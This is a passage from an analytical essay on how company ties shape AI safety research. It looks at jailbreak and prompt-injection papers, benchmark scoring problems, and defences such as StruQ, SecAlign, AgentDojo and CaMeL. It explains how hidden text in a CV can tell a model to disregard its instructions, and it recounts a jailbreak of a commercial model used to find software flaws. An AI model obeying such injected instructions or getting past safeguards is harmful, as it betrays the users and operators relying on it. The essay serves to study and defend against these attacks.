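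Testing could include products already in use. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to check for this, and the models classified only about 15–35% of the testing papers as dealing substantively with what happens after release. That range is rough because each model left many papers unclassified.

Strauss and colleagues found only four papers, from companies and universities together, on moderation and filtering, which screen what goes into a chatbot and what comes out. Few defences are more product-relevant, so this finding doesn't fit the idea that companies mainly publish product defences. Companies may keep such work to themselves or describe it in the documents they release with each model, which the study excluded. Either way, publication counts probably understate how much companies care about product defences.

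### High-risk uses

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for work on eight areas they considered high-risk. They found 67 company papers, or 4% of the companies' total, and 217 university papers, or 6%. These are percentages of all generative AI papers, not just safety papers, so they don't show what share of company safety research addresses these risks.

| Area | Company papers | Share of company total | University papers | Share of university total | Classed as safety |
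|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% | 55% |
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% | 26% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% | 18% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% | 38% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% | 85% |
| Effects on behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% | 28% |
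| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% | 94% |

The overall shares were 4% for companies and 6% for universities, but the gap varied widely between areas. Accuracy took up twice as large a share of the companies' papers as of the universities'. Reducing risk in this area also improves the product most obviously, since customers dislike invented facts. Without accuracy papers, the companies' total falls to about 3% and the universities' to about 5%. Universities did much more on medicine and misinformation, but hardly any more on effects on behaviour. None of the behavioural papers from either group covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

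The keyword searches are crude. The medical search used the terms "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper that refers only to patients. It would also count a paper on summarising hospital notes even if the paper mentioned no harm. Only a quarter of the medical papers and under a fifth of the finance papers were about safety. If the percentages in the last column apply to the adjusted counts, the eight areas together contain roughly 115 safety papers, about a sixth of the safety total. On that estimate, the neglect looks less severe than the 4% and 6% figures suggest, although many of those papers concern accuracy or auditing.

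The six universities in the data are all large American ones with strong computer science departments, and the data include no Chinese companies. This choice of institutions excludes, for example, a psychologist in Amsterdam who studies attachment to chatbots.

Coverage of company websites is uneven too. Strauss and colleagues collected research posts as well as papers from the Anthropic and OpenAI sites, but did not collect papers by hand from Meta's. Meta's count of 64 papers is therefore probably too low, which makes comparisons between individual companies risky. The article also names three different OpenAI models as the one used for classification, which would make the work hard to repeat exactly.

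The one-category rule probably makes the "risks after release" category look emptier than it should, because several papers on flattery and persuasion went into alignment instead. This is partly why Strauss and colleagues ran the separate search, which is cruder than the classification but better evidence of whether anyone was studying these effects.

### Defending the product and studying its effects

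Companies have good reasons to publish work that improves a model and few to publish evidence that it hurts people. A defence can reduce a company's liability, whereas a study of harm can increase it by showing that the company knew about the harm. Strauss and colleagues similarly argue that the companies best placed to see commercial risks also have economic and reputational reasons to play them down.

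This makes the fourth premise, as people often state it, ambiguous. The claim that companies make safety research too focused on products could mean that there are too many defences or too many studies of how products affect people. Company incentives favour the defences and discourage the studies. If those incentives influenced academics, we would expect Ines to be more likely to build a prompt-injection filter and less likely to study lonely chatbot users, although both projects are about products on sale today.

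Companies do publish some research on products in use. Anthropic's researchers have studied flattery, and its pilot with outside groups looked at real conversations. OpenAI regularly reports on people who use its models for malicious purposes, as the Future of Life Institute notes. But Strauss and colleagues complain that companies' disclosures are almost entirely about abuse, with little about harm from ordinary commercial use, such as a chatbot that keeps people talking because attention is profitable.

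Lawsuits could change this by making some research on present harms attractive to companies. By mid-2026, families had brought a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots had encouraged or affirmed self-harm. If companies start losing these cases, a method that detects a user's unhealthy attachment to a chatbot and encourages them to take a break could become product-relevant, because it would reduce liability. Research that shows how large the problem is, such as a study measuring how many users have such an attachment, would still be awkward for the companies.

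### Why academics leave the same gaps

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) looked for research on addiction and deskilling (the loss of abilities that people stop practising) as effects of relying on chatbots. They found that both subjects received far less attention than hate speech, harmful content, misuse or factual errors in the documents that seven leading developers published with their models between 2022 and 2025.

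Leading academic AI conferences also published little on threats to users' thinking or mental health. Keyword searches of about 18,000 papers from 2025 found 10 on these topics, including two on addiction and none on deskilling. The searches surely missed some relevant papers that use other words, and psychologists publish elsewhere, but even several times as many papers would be a tiny share of the total. The pattern was similar at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability where one would expect more interest in how technology affects people.

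Chalkidis and Søgaard offer five explanations, which they say rest heavily on their own perception. Companies must comply with existing laws, and they favour work that makes customers trust and enjoy a product. Academics follow companies because companies have the money, computing power and talent. The other two explanations would apply even if companies had no influence. A violent image is easier to identify than a slow loss of critical thinking. Researchers who need to publish prefer problems where they expect quick progress, whereas measuring deskilling would mean following people across many conversations.

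*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) compares safety and ethics research in a set of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model used titles and abstracts to classify 2,182 of them as safety papers and 4,226 as ethics papers. The study defines safety as preventing misuse, loss of control and catastrophe in highly capable systems, while ethics includes discrimination, privacy and copyright. Of the safety papers, 11% mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Some of that gap follows from the definitions, as Silva acknowledges for research on bias.

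The difference in evidence is harder to attribute to definitions. Deployed systems provided evidence for 0.8% of safety papers and 4.8% of ethics papers, while studies of people provided evidence for 1.1% and 10.5%, respectively. Ethics researchers write about harm to people far more often, but even they rarely have evidence from products in use. Limited access to usage records probably holds back both groups.

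Silva's counts bear directly on the fifth premise, that other important problems lose work. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. But ethics papers rose too, from 318 to 1,213, and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total. This looks more like new people arriving in safety than ethics researchers leaving their subject. The ethics share did fall at the machine-learning and language conferences, to 4.2% in 2025. Individual topics may also have shrunk while ethics as a whole grew. But addiction and deskilling seem to have had little work to lose, because hardly anyone at these conferences had started studying them.

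### The split between safety and ethics researchers

Roytburg and Miller suggest a different reason for the gaps. In their account, safety research grew out of philosophical worries that a very powerful AI system might destroy humanity, so safety researchers look for danger in the model's goals and abilities. Ethics researchers draw on social theory and studies of technology, and look for danger in how institutions use AI. A student who learns the subject from safety researchers might never think of studying a hiring tool, whether or not she hopes to work for a company.

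The two groups also criticize each other's work. Many ethics researchers think work on extinction diverts money and attention from people AI is already harming. Engineers complain that they can't work out from a demand for "justice" what to change in a model.

To measure the split, Roytburg and Miller used 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords to sort the 6,442 papers in their dataset into 2,874 that were purely safety, 2,959 purely ethics and 609 mixed. They then labelled authors by their papers and found that 83% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. Of the pairs with one person in each camp, 16.9% were connected within five steps from co-author to co-author, compared with 21.5% if the labels had been random.

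The two camps are separate, but less so than the 83% suggests. More than half of the people in the network had keywords from both lists in their papers, so they had done at least some work that touched on the other side's subjects. The camps also depend on a few well-connected people to link them, but most of that concentration comes from the way scientists collaborate in general. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88% of the shortest routes between the camps, and the figure was still 86% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

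The split can explain why safety papers seldom mention people, but it doesn't explain why FAccT has so little on addiction. It also isn't fully independent of companies. Delaney and colleagues write that concern about large-scale AI risks was an important reason for founding all three companies they studied, and Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and this concern for the companies' choice of topics. An academic and a company researcher may choose the same problem because they learned from the same books, and the company may then hire the academic because they agree.

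Researchers could start to separate these explanations by combining existing data. The conference classification shows which safety papers have ties to companies, and Silva's method shows whether a paper mentions harm to people. If company influence causes the neglect, papers with company ties should mention such harm less often than papers on the same topic without them. If the shared outlook causes it, academics who have never had a company tie, including those funded by philanthropists worried about extinction, should mention such harm about as rarely as academics with ties. Researchers would need to check CVs to identify the academics without ties, since many past placements aren't listed anywhere else.

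## Why there are so many jailbreak papers

A company that sells a chatbot has an interest in how people get round its refusals, and academics have written many papers on the subject. If company ties change which problems academics choose (the third premise) and push them towards defences that are useful for products (the fourth), jailbreak research is a good place to look for the effect.

In the conference classification, 298 safety papers are about adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail. Another 286 are about red-teaming and 199 about safeguards. Each paper has only one category, so these total 783 of the 2,328 safety papers, or about a third. Not all of them concern jailbreaks, because robustness research also covers prompt injections and doctored images, and red teams may look for problems other than broken refusals. But some jailbreak papers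 are probably in other categories, such as alignment training, and the count excludes security conferences.

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a narrower count. It draws on four reading lists that researchers maintain online and covers papers from the two years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Excluding benchmarks (shared tests for comparing models or methods), it counts 246 papers on jailbreaks, 103 on models inventing facts and 33 on prompt injection. The lists reflect their curators' tastes, but taste alone probably doesn't explain why jailbreak papers outnumber prompt injection papers by about seven to one. The ratio is also hard to explain if the literature simply follows companies' needs, since prompt injection directly threatens their paying customers. But agents that read email and browse the web were still new in 2024, so companies had less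 need for research on prompt injection then than they do now.

### Small gains on old weaknesses

The best-known criticism of jailbreak papers is *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a 2025 post on the ICLR conference's blog by Rando, who works in the field himself. He argued that academics had turned jailbreaks into a new ImageNet competition, in which research groups spent years competing for slightly better accuracy on a collection of labelled pictures. He thought the early jailbreak papers mattered because they showed that refusal training was easy to defeat and that attackers could automate the work. But too many later papers, he wrote, take a model known to be vulnerable and raise the success rate by about 5%. He noted that researchers testing a defence still use one of the original automated attacks rather than its slightly better successors.

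Rando compared this with research on buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug in ordinary software. After the founding paper, the papers that mattered either exploited the bug in a fundamentally new way or defended against it. Security researchers didn't write hundreds more papers that each described another overflow.

He set three tests for a jailbreak paper at a main conference. It should break a model or defence whose makers claim it is robust. It should not be a variation on a known weakness, such as a small change that gets an old attack past a patch. It should explore new kinds of threat, in new commercial models or in models that handle more than text. Academics who followed this advice would spend more of their time on companies' latest products, without any company asking them to.

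The version on ICLR's site also records three replies. The first was that people are bad at judging the impact of their own work, so reviewers should share the job. Rando accepted this but thought a little self-examination would still help. The second was that even incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agreed, but would rather see those people work on problems where an extra researcher makes more difference. The third was that systems really are getting harder to break. Rando said that every system so far had still been broken in some way, and he attributed most of the added difficulty to the many extra components around closed commercial models. In his view, these components protect users but make it harder for outsiders to tell whether anyone understands the underlying problem better.

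Rando did not say how many papers fail his tests, so his post is expert testimony about the field rather than a measurement of it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a broader case in a companion paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. They argued that researchers had made slow progress even on toy problems, such as tiny changes to an image, and that language models had made the problems both harder and vaguer.

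### Scores that are hard to compare

Researchers compete for higher scores, but the scores aren't comparable enough to measure progress. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets the model to comply. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that common test sets contain only 100 to 500 requests and that researchers often use a fraction of those, sometimes as few as 40. If an attack works on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%, so two attacks whose scores differ by ten points could be equally good.

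Small choices in the software also affect how often an attack succeeds. Beyer and colleagues ran one standard attack on one open model in several ways that a careful researcher might choose. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, but it fell to 47% when they left out the standing instructions that normally come before a conversation.

The way responses are judged can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attacks on three open models, using the same 50 requests. The top-scoring attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. The same attack came last, at 2.7%, when a language model judged whether the response gave a specific and convincing answer. The researchers read one model's 50 responses to this attack and found that 31 merely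 restated the request.

They also showed how much an attack's success rate depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt on a request has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. An attack that works on 1% of attempts will succeed on about 60% of requests within 90 attempts. On one model, changing the number of attempts and how one attack searched for a success moved it from 32 points ahead of a rival to 50 points behind. Nguyen and colleagues did not test these differences for statistical significance and had no independent labels to show which judge was right.

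*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human ratings of 6,642 responses that an automated judge had already classed as harmful. Four other automated judges from the literature did only slightly better than chance, on average, at matching the human ratings. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of the responses as harmful, although the percentages printed beside the counts are swapped. The count is this low even though the raters classed a response as harmful if it partly complied, even when its information was wrong. Part of the problem is that some attacks make up to 10,000 attempts on a request, and with that many attempts a judge is bound to raise some false alarms. The raters didn't look at responses that the first judge had classed as safe, so the study doesn't show how many successful attacks the judges miss.

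Researchers have known about the problem for most of the field's short history. In 2024, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* found that most jailbreak papers claimed high effectiveness and that many of these claims were greatly exaggerated.

### What an attack is worth to a defender

A jailbreak is an attack, which a company can't build into a chatbot, so it isn't a product-relevant defence by the definition used for the fourth premise. But a company can use a jailbreak to find a weakness or to train the model to refuse, so an attack paper may still lead to a defence. There is a little evidence on how often this happens.

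*How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ranked ten kinds of attack by how often each one broke an undefended model, and again by how much a defence improved when it was built from examples of that attack. The two rankings barely matched, with a correlation of 0.215, where 1 means identical order. The most successful attack ranked seventh for improving the defence, and one that never succeeded ranked second. The study tested only one small open model with one simple defence, and ten attacks are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The result still counts against the assumption that a paper reporting a more successful attack must be more helpful to defenders.

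Attack papers also seem to outnumber defence papers. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. In another 21 surveys, the average ratio of attacks to defences was 2.15. A few lopsided surveys pull that figure up, and the average counts, about 42 attacks and 29 defences, give a ratio nearer 1.4. Most of these reviews cover older subjects such as image recognition and speech. The four surveys about language models together count 156 attack papers and 86 defence papers.

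Zhang suggests that part of the gap may arise because companies don't publish their defences. Academics can also show that a system breaks without having to build a robust one. Making a product robust takes engineering that universities seldom do.

The figure of a third is therefore misleading when applied to the fourth premise. Only the 199 safeguards papers, under 9% of the safety total, can be identified as defences from their label, though some of the robustness papers will be defences too. If company ties had pushed the literature towards product defences, there would presumably be more of them.

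### Who writes and pays for them

Six recent papers on how to test jailbreaks give a rough idea of who does this work: those by Nguyen, Beyer, Zhou, Chu and Rando, each with colleagues, and *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Nearly all their authors are at universities and research institutes in Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, Canada and China. One author of the Rando paper was at Google DeepMind, and one author of the Chu paper was at Flexera, a software company unlikely to be on a list of AI labs. The conference classification would still count two of the six papers as having a tie, because some of their authors belong to Mila, a Montreal institute on its list.

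Such papers often acknowledge public funding. The European Union funded the work of Nguyen and colleagues. China's National Natural Science Foundation supported *JailMeter* (2026), a method for scoring attacks. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (2026) had a grant from the Canadian government's AI safety institute and used a public computing service. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) came out of a hackathon that Apart Research hosted in June 2026.

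Nine papers can illustrate the range without establishing a rate, and critics of jailbreak research may have weaker ties to companies than the people who write most of it. The benchmarks the rest of the field relies on would make a better sample. Chu and colleagues identified 31 safety benchmarks, 12 of them on jailbreaks, and recorded which had authors from industry. Company involvement made no detectable difference to how often other researchers cited a benchmark, although with only 31 to compare, they could have missed a moderate difference. The paper doesn't list the affiliations for each benchmark.

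Many of the benchmarks rely on OpenAI's products. Of the 27 with public code, 21 use the company's software library. JailbreakBench, one of the most cited, includes Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich as a co-author, and he also commented on drafts of Rando's post. Its public files contain responses from two OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4) and two open models. A university group can depend on OpenAI in this way without having any other tie to it.

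### Five explanations

Each of the usual explanations for the number of jailbreak papers implies something about authors, models and money.

| Explanation | Who would write the papers | Which models they would attack | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company interest | Company staff, interns and grant-holders | The company's current products | Companies |
| Low cost | Groups with little computing power, in any country | Small open models and cheap interfaces | Anyone, since little money is needed |
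| Easy scoring | People who need a result soon, especially students | Whatever the standard tests use, however old | Anyone |
| Reviewers' habits | People trained in earlier research on attacks | The models in earlier accepted papers | Ordinary academic funders |
| Real security need | Security specialists in universities, companies and government | The most capable models in public use | Governments and companies |

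Direct company involvement is a poor explanation for the number of jailbreak papers. About five in six of the 2026 safety papers had no tie to any organisation on the conference classification's list, though that list is incomplete. The figure covers all safety research, but the compilers have published their data, so someone could calculate a separate figure for red-teaming. The choice of models also counts against direct involvement. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues were still attacking Llama 2, an open model from 2023, and a company gains very little from another demonstration that Llama 2 can be jailbroken.

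Students may still write jailbreak papers with a future employer in mind, which wouldn't show in a paper's affiliations or acknowledgements. But that motive would lead them to other topics too. Anthropic's advertisement for fellows lists interpretability and model organisms alongside robustness. There are more than twice as many conference papers on interpretability as on red-teaming, and five on model organisms. Hiring may help explain why students avoid subjects that no company advertises, but it does much less to explain why they choose jailbreaks over the other subjects that companies advertise.

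### Cost and scoring

Jailbreak research can be done quickly and with modest computing resources, which helps explain why there are so many papers. Nguyen et al. and Zhou et al. attacked only open models with seven or eight billion parameters, which a university group can run on its own machines. A project can also go from a hackathon to a paper within five months.

Jailbreak research can take a lot of computing time, however. Beyer and colleagues calculated that one standard automated attack, at its default settings, needs 256,000 passes through the target model for every request. This is one reason researchers cut down the test sets. Each group saves computing time, but the next has to rerun all the earlier attacks on its own selection of requests for a fair comparison, so the field as a whole uses more.

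Researchers also use open models for reasons other than cost. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models because companies change or withdraw them without notice, and because sending harmful requests had often led to account suspensions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), which set out the safe-harbour proposal, reports that researchers would prefer to attack deployed systems, since those have millions of users, but that rigorous work needs deeper access than companies give. This claim rests on informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues. If it is right, the heavy use of open models reflects companies' rules more than what academics want to study.

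Easy scoring explains the form of jailbreak papers better than their number. A jailbreak paper can report a single success rate that is higher than the last paper's, and a program can calculate it overnight. A study of whether chatbots make people lonelier has no equivalent score. Easy scoring would also explain why researchers kept reporting success rates after 2024, when they had good evidence that the rates were inflated. A company protecting a product would have more reason to care whether the attacks were real. But interpretability has no comparable score and is still the largest category of conference safety papers, so a subject can grow without one.

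### Reviewers' habits

Many academics studied attacks on AI systems long before chatbots. Researchers showed in 2014 that tiny changes to a picture could make a program misclassify it, and adversarial robustness was the largest category of conference safety papers from 2020 to 2022, before most of the companies in question sold chatbots. There were only 105 safety papers in those three years, but when language models arrived, their authors and reviewers were already in place and had a format ready, which was to break each new model after it came out.

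Zhang argues that reviewers hold attacks and defences to different standards. An attack has to succeed only once, on one model, under conditions the researcher picks, while a defence has to survive every attack the reviewers can think of without making the model slower or less useful. Even then, a later paper may break the defence. Each new product also gives attackers a new target, which lets them claim originality again.

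The balance between attacks and defences varies by venue, as this account would predict. In Zhang's data, security venues published 2.1 attack papers for every defence paper, and the ratio was 3.5 at USENIX Security, a leading security conference. The ratio at AI venues was 1.12 overall, and NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each had slightly more defences than attacks. It is hard to see why company influence would produce this pattern. Reviewers' preferences could, but so could authors choosing to send their attack papers to security conferences. Zhang counted papers that later reviews had cited, and nobody in this debate seems to have looked at the papers that conferences rejected.

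### A real security need

Some jailbreaks have serious consequences. Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government placed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. Access returned on 1 July. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

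Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor because several weaker models could find the same flaws, but it still trained a new filter. The filter blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards. Here the company's commercial interest and the public's interest in security supported the same research, and an academic who took it up might be serving either or both. The people who found the weakness, though, worked for a company and were testing its newest product.

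Government funding for academic jailbreak research, in Canada and the European Union for example, also suggests that the research meets a need beyond companies' convenience. The choice of models is again the weak point of this explanation. Work on old open models can be useful for security, since some attacks developed on one model also work on others, as Rando notes. But a researcher mainly concerned with security would want to know how much harm a jailbreak makes possible, and the attack success rate doesn't measure that.

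After the Fable episode, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale rates jailbreaks by how much they add to the tools attackers already have, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use, and how easily someone could find them. A jailbreak with a reported success rate of 90% in an academic paper on a three-year-old open model can still score close to zero on the first criterion.

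## Prompt-injection defences built by students with companies

Prompt injection is a better place than jailbreaks to look for company influence on academics. Companies sell assistants that read email and browse the web, so defences clearly matter to their products, and university researchers have worked on defences with both Meta and Google. The order of events is also easier to check for a few named people than for hundreds of papers. If the topic came before the company tie, that is better evidence of selection, or of the company adopting the work, than of steering.

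### Why assistants obey strangers

A language model receives its user's request and any material it has fetched as one stretch of text, and it can't reliably distinguish which parts are instructions. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an employer that uses a model to score CVs from 1 to 10. An applicant adds a line in tiny type telling the model to disregard its instructions and print 10, and the model may do so. The paper compares this to early payphones, which carried control signals on the same channel as callers' voices. A caller could phone for free by playing the right tone into the handset with a toy whistle from a cereal box. Phone companies eventually fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

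There are two main ways to try to protect a language model from prompt injection. One is to train the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. This needs no extra computation once the model is in use, but a well-designed attack may still get through. The other is to restrict the surrounding software, so that a misled model can't send the email or make the payment the attacker wants. This can give firmer guarantees, but it may also block legitimate tasks or repeatedly ask the user for approval. Berkeley and Meta researchers worked mainly on training, while ETH Zurich and Google researchers worked on the software.

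### Berkeley and Meta

StruQ (February 2024) lists the University of California, Berkeley as the only affiliation for its four authors. Their system puts special markers between the user's instruction and outside material, and a filter strips those markers from the outside material itself. They trained models on examples with a stray instruction in the outside material to teach the models to ignore such instructions. After this training, handwritten attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. An automated attack that searches for effective strings of characters still succeeded 58% of the time on one model, down from 97%.

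That October, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, added examples of what the model should not do. Each training example paired a good answer, which obeyed the user, with a bad one, which obeyed the attacker. Training minimises

−log σ(β(*g* − *b*)),

where *g* measures how much more probable the good answer has become than it was under the original model, on a logarithmic scale, and *b* measures the same for the bad answer. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The quantity shrinks as the model comes to favour the good answer over the bad one. On one model with eight billion parameters, the strongest attack they tried succeeded 45% of the time against StruQ and 8% against SecAlign.

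By then Sizhe Chen, first author on both papers, was affiliated with Berkeley and Meta. Four of the other five authors worked at Meta. The project was supported by the Meta-BAIR Commons, a programme linking the company with Berkeley's AI researchers. The title page doesn't show whether Chen was a student, or whether the Meta affiliation came from an internship or a longer appointment.

Meta's computing power was probably not essential to SecAlign, because training needed only four GPUs, the number available to a typical academic in the 2024 survey. But Meta's researchers did bring relevant experience, as two of them had helped create AdvPrompter, one of the automated attacks the team used to test the defence.

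In the next project, *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign to a Meta model with 70 billion parameters and found that it resisted attacks but no longer did most of the tasks it was given. The injected instruction had nearly always come at the end of SecAlign's training examples, so the model had learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In an assistant, that is often the user's own request. The team moved about half of the injected instructions to the beginning. They also replaced the sample answers in the training data, which came from an older system, with answers from the model they were training.

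| Test on the 70-billion-parameter model | No defence | SecAlign | Meta SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks completed, no attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Successful attacks during office tasks | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Web tasks completed, no attack | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Successful automated attacks tailored to the model | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

Only this model completed more office tasks after the training. Three others completed one or two percentage points fewer after the same training. In the last row, nearly half the attacks still work, and Chen and colleagues say they haven't solved prompt injection.

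They released the defended models under licences that allow commercial use, but they don't name any Meta product that uses one. Several months after the first version of StruQ, OpenAI introduced a related method, the "instruction hierarchy", which ranks instructions by their source, and used it in GPT-4o mini. Chen and colleagues regard this method as a generalisation of StruQ but do not claim that OpenAI took the idea from them.

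The Berkeley group was clearly interested in the topic before its tie to Meta, since all four StruQ authors had also worked on Jatmo, a 2023 defence against the same attacks. But its interest may not have predated all its company ties. StruQ's acknowledgements list nine sources of support, including OpenAI, Google and IBM as well as the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy. They don't specify what each one paid for, so OpenAI's or Google's money could have encouraged the work or merely helped to fund a group that had already chosen it.

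### ETH Zurich and Google

Edoardo Debenedetti was a doctoral student under Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich. In his second year, he said in an interview for EPFL's *CYBER-DEFENCE FELLOWSHIPS* that AI systems would soon be able to act on their users' behalf. He wanted to study the risks this created and how to prevent attacks. His fellowship came from a Swiss cyber-defence programme, and he had interned as a master's student at the campus that runs it. If a placement steered him towards security, it is at least as likely to have been a government placement as a company one.

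*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, June 2024) introduced a set of simulated applications for testing assistants. An assistant might have to pay a bill or book a hotel while an attacker's instruction sits in a document it reads. Pairing 97 ordinary tasks with the attacks that fit each application gives 629 tests. A program checks what the assistant did, such as whether it sent money to the attacker. The team avoided using another language model as the judge because the hidden instruction might fool that model too.

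GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, resisted attacks poorly in some applications. In a simulated version of the messaging service Slack, the attacker succeeded 92% of the time. A simple restriction, requiring the assistant to choose its tools before reading any outside material, cut the attack success rate to 7.5% across the whole set of tests. For example, an assistant asked to summarise some emails could choose the tool for reading them and then have no way to send any. But in 17% of the tests, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack, so the restriction couldn't help.

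For those cases, Debenedetti and colleagues suggested separating a model that plans the work from isolated models that read untrusted text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Tramèr and researchers at Google published in March 2025, follows that suggestion. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains how the system builds on a design he proposed in 2023 as an independent software developer, outside universities and large companies.

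Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. The first model receives only that request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts an address. The software running the program records that the address came from an untrusted email. It sends the reminder only if the security rules allow that recipient, and otherwise asks the user. In Willison's original design, an instruction hidden in the email could have made the second model return an attacker's address, and the reminder would have gone there.

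Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* reports that CaMeL stopped all known prompt injections in the team's tests and still completed most tasks. But Willison points out that somebody has to write and maintain the security rules, and that users who get too many approval requests may start approving everything.

Willison presents CaMeL as a Google DeepMind paper, whereas Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, presents it as the work of its grantee Tramèr and his collaborators and doesn't mention Google. Schmidt Sciences paid for researchers' time and computing. Google's clearest contribution was staff, since only two of the paper's ten authors, Debenedetti and Tramèr, had worked on AgentDojo. Neither Willison nor Schmidt Sciences says whether Debenedetti was on a placement at Google.

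Part of the idea reached a Google product. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a browser assistant in which a separate model can veto each proposed action. This model sees a description of the action but none of the web page's text, so the page can't mislead it directly. Parker, who works on Chrome's security, says CaMeL and Willison's design partly inspired this approach. However, Chrome's planning model still reads web pages, and a language model checks the proposed actions, whereas CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the planner and relies on fixed rules.

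Debenedetti had his topic before he worked with Google on prompt injection, but he had already had contact with people at Google. His homepage lists two 2023 publications with Nicholas Carlini, who was then at Google and later co-authored CaMeL. One was about privacy and the other about evading programs that block harmful content. Tramèr had also spent a year at Google Brain after his doctorate. These links could have influenced Debenedetti informally, but AgentDojo had no Google authors, and its acknowledgements list only Swiss public funders. Three of its authors were, however, also affiliated with a start-up, Invariant Labs.

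AgentDojo also gave academics influence over companies. The CaMeL paper used it to show that its system worked, and the office tasks in the Meta SecAlign table come from it. In May 2026, *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* still used it to compare 13 models from six providers. A mostly university team supplied a test that company researchers adopted, which is the reverse of Ahmed's worry that academics in AI research would follow industry's lead if industry supplied the tests.

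### Staying with a topic

A company can also influence researchers by making it easier to stay with a topic they chose. Debenedetti's earlier papers covered privacy, jailbreaks and the robustness of image classifiers, but on his homepage he now describes his research as focused on prompt injection and the security of AI agents. After CaMeL, he and Tramèr wrote another paper on the subject with people from IBM, Google and Microsoft. Willison (2025) recommends it in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Debenedetti has since taken a job at the AI Sequrity Company while finishing his doctorate.

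Chen has likewise kept working on prompt injection, with at least three more papers on it in 2026. Company support may have helped keep both of them on the topic, but so may their success. A student whose benchmark becomes a standard test has good reason to continue, regardless of who funds the work. The best defences also still fail against determined attackers, which is another reason to stay with the problem.

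### The problem Amazon set

The Amazon Nova AI Challenge is much more likely to be a case of a company steering research, because Amazon, which sponsors the contest, chose the problem before any team applied. The contest concerns assistants that write software, so its problem is related to prompt injection but distinct from it. In the first round's rules, Amazon asked students to stop these assistants from helping to write malicious code or producing code with security flaws.

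*Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) describes a series of tournaments among ten university teams. Five teams built safer assistants, and five built automated attackers that held long conversations with those assistants. The winning defenders worked on an eight-billion-parameter model that Amazon supplied, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge highlights secure AI development under real attack scenarios* (2025).

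The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign won the defending side in July 2025 and Purdue won the attacking side, according to Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI*. The runners-up were the Czech Technical University in Prague and NOVA University in Portugal. These results rank the teams against each other but don't show how well the winning assistant would resist attackers outside the contest.

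Amazon ran a second round in 2026, again with ten teams. Teams now had to build or attack assistants that develop whole web applications over several exchanges with a user. In its rules, Amazon asked the builders to make their assistants more capable as well as secure, so part of the students' work was ordinary product development. Teams could customise Amazon's Nova models, using tools and computing power that the University of Washington's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge returns with Nova Forge access for competing teams* describes as historically out of reach for university research.

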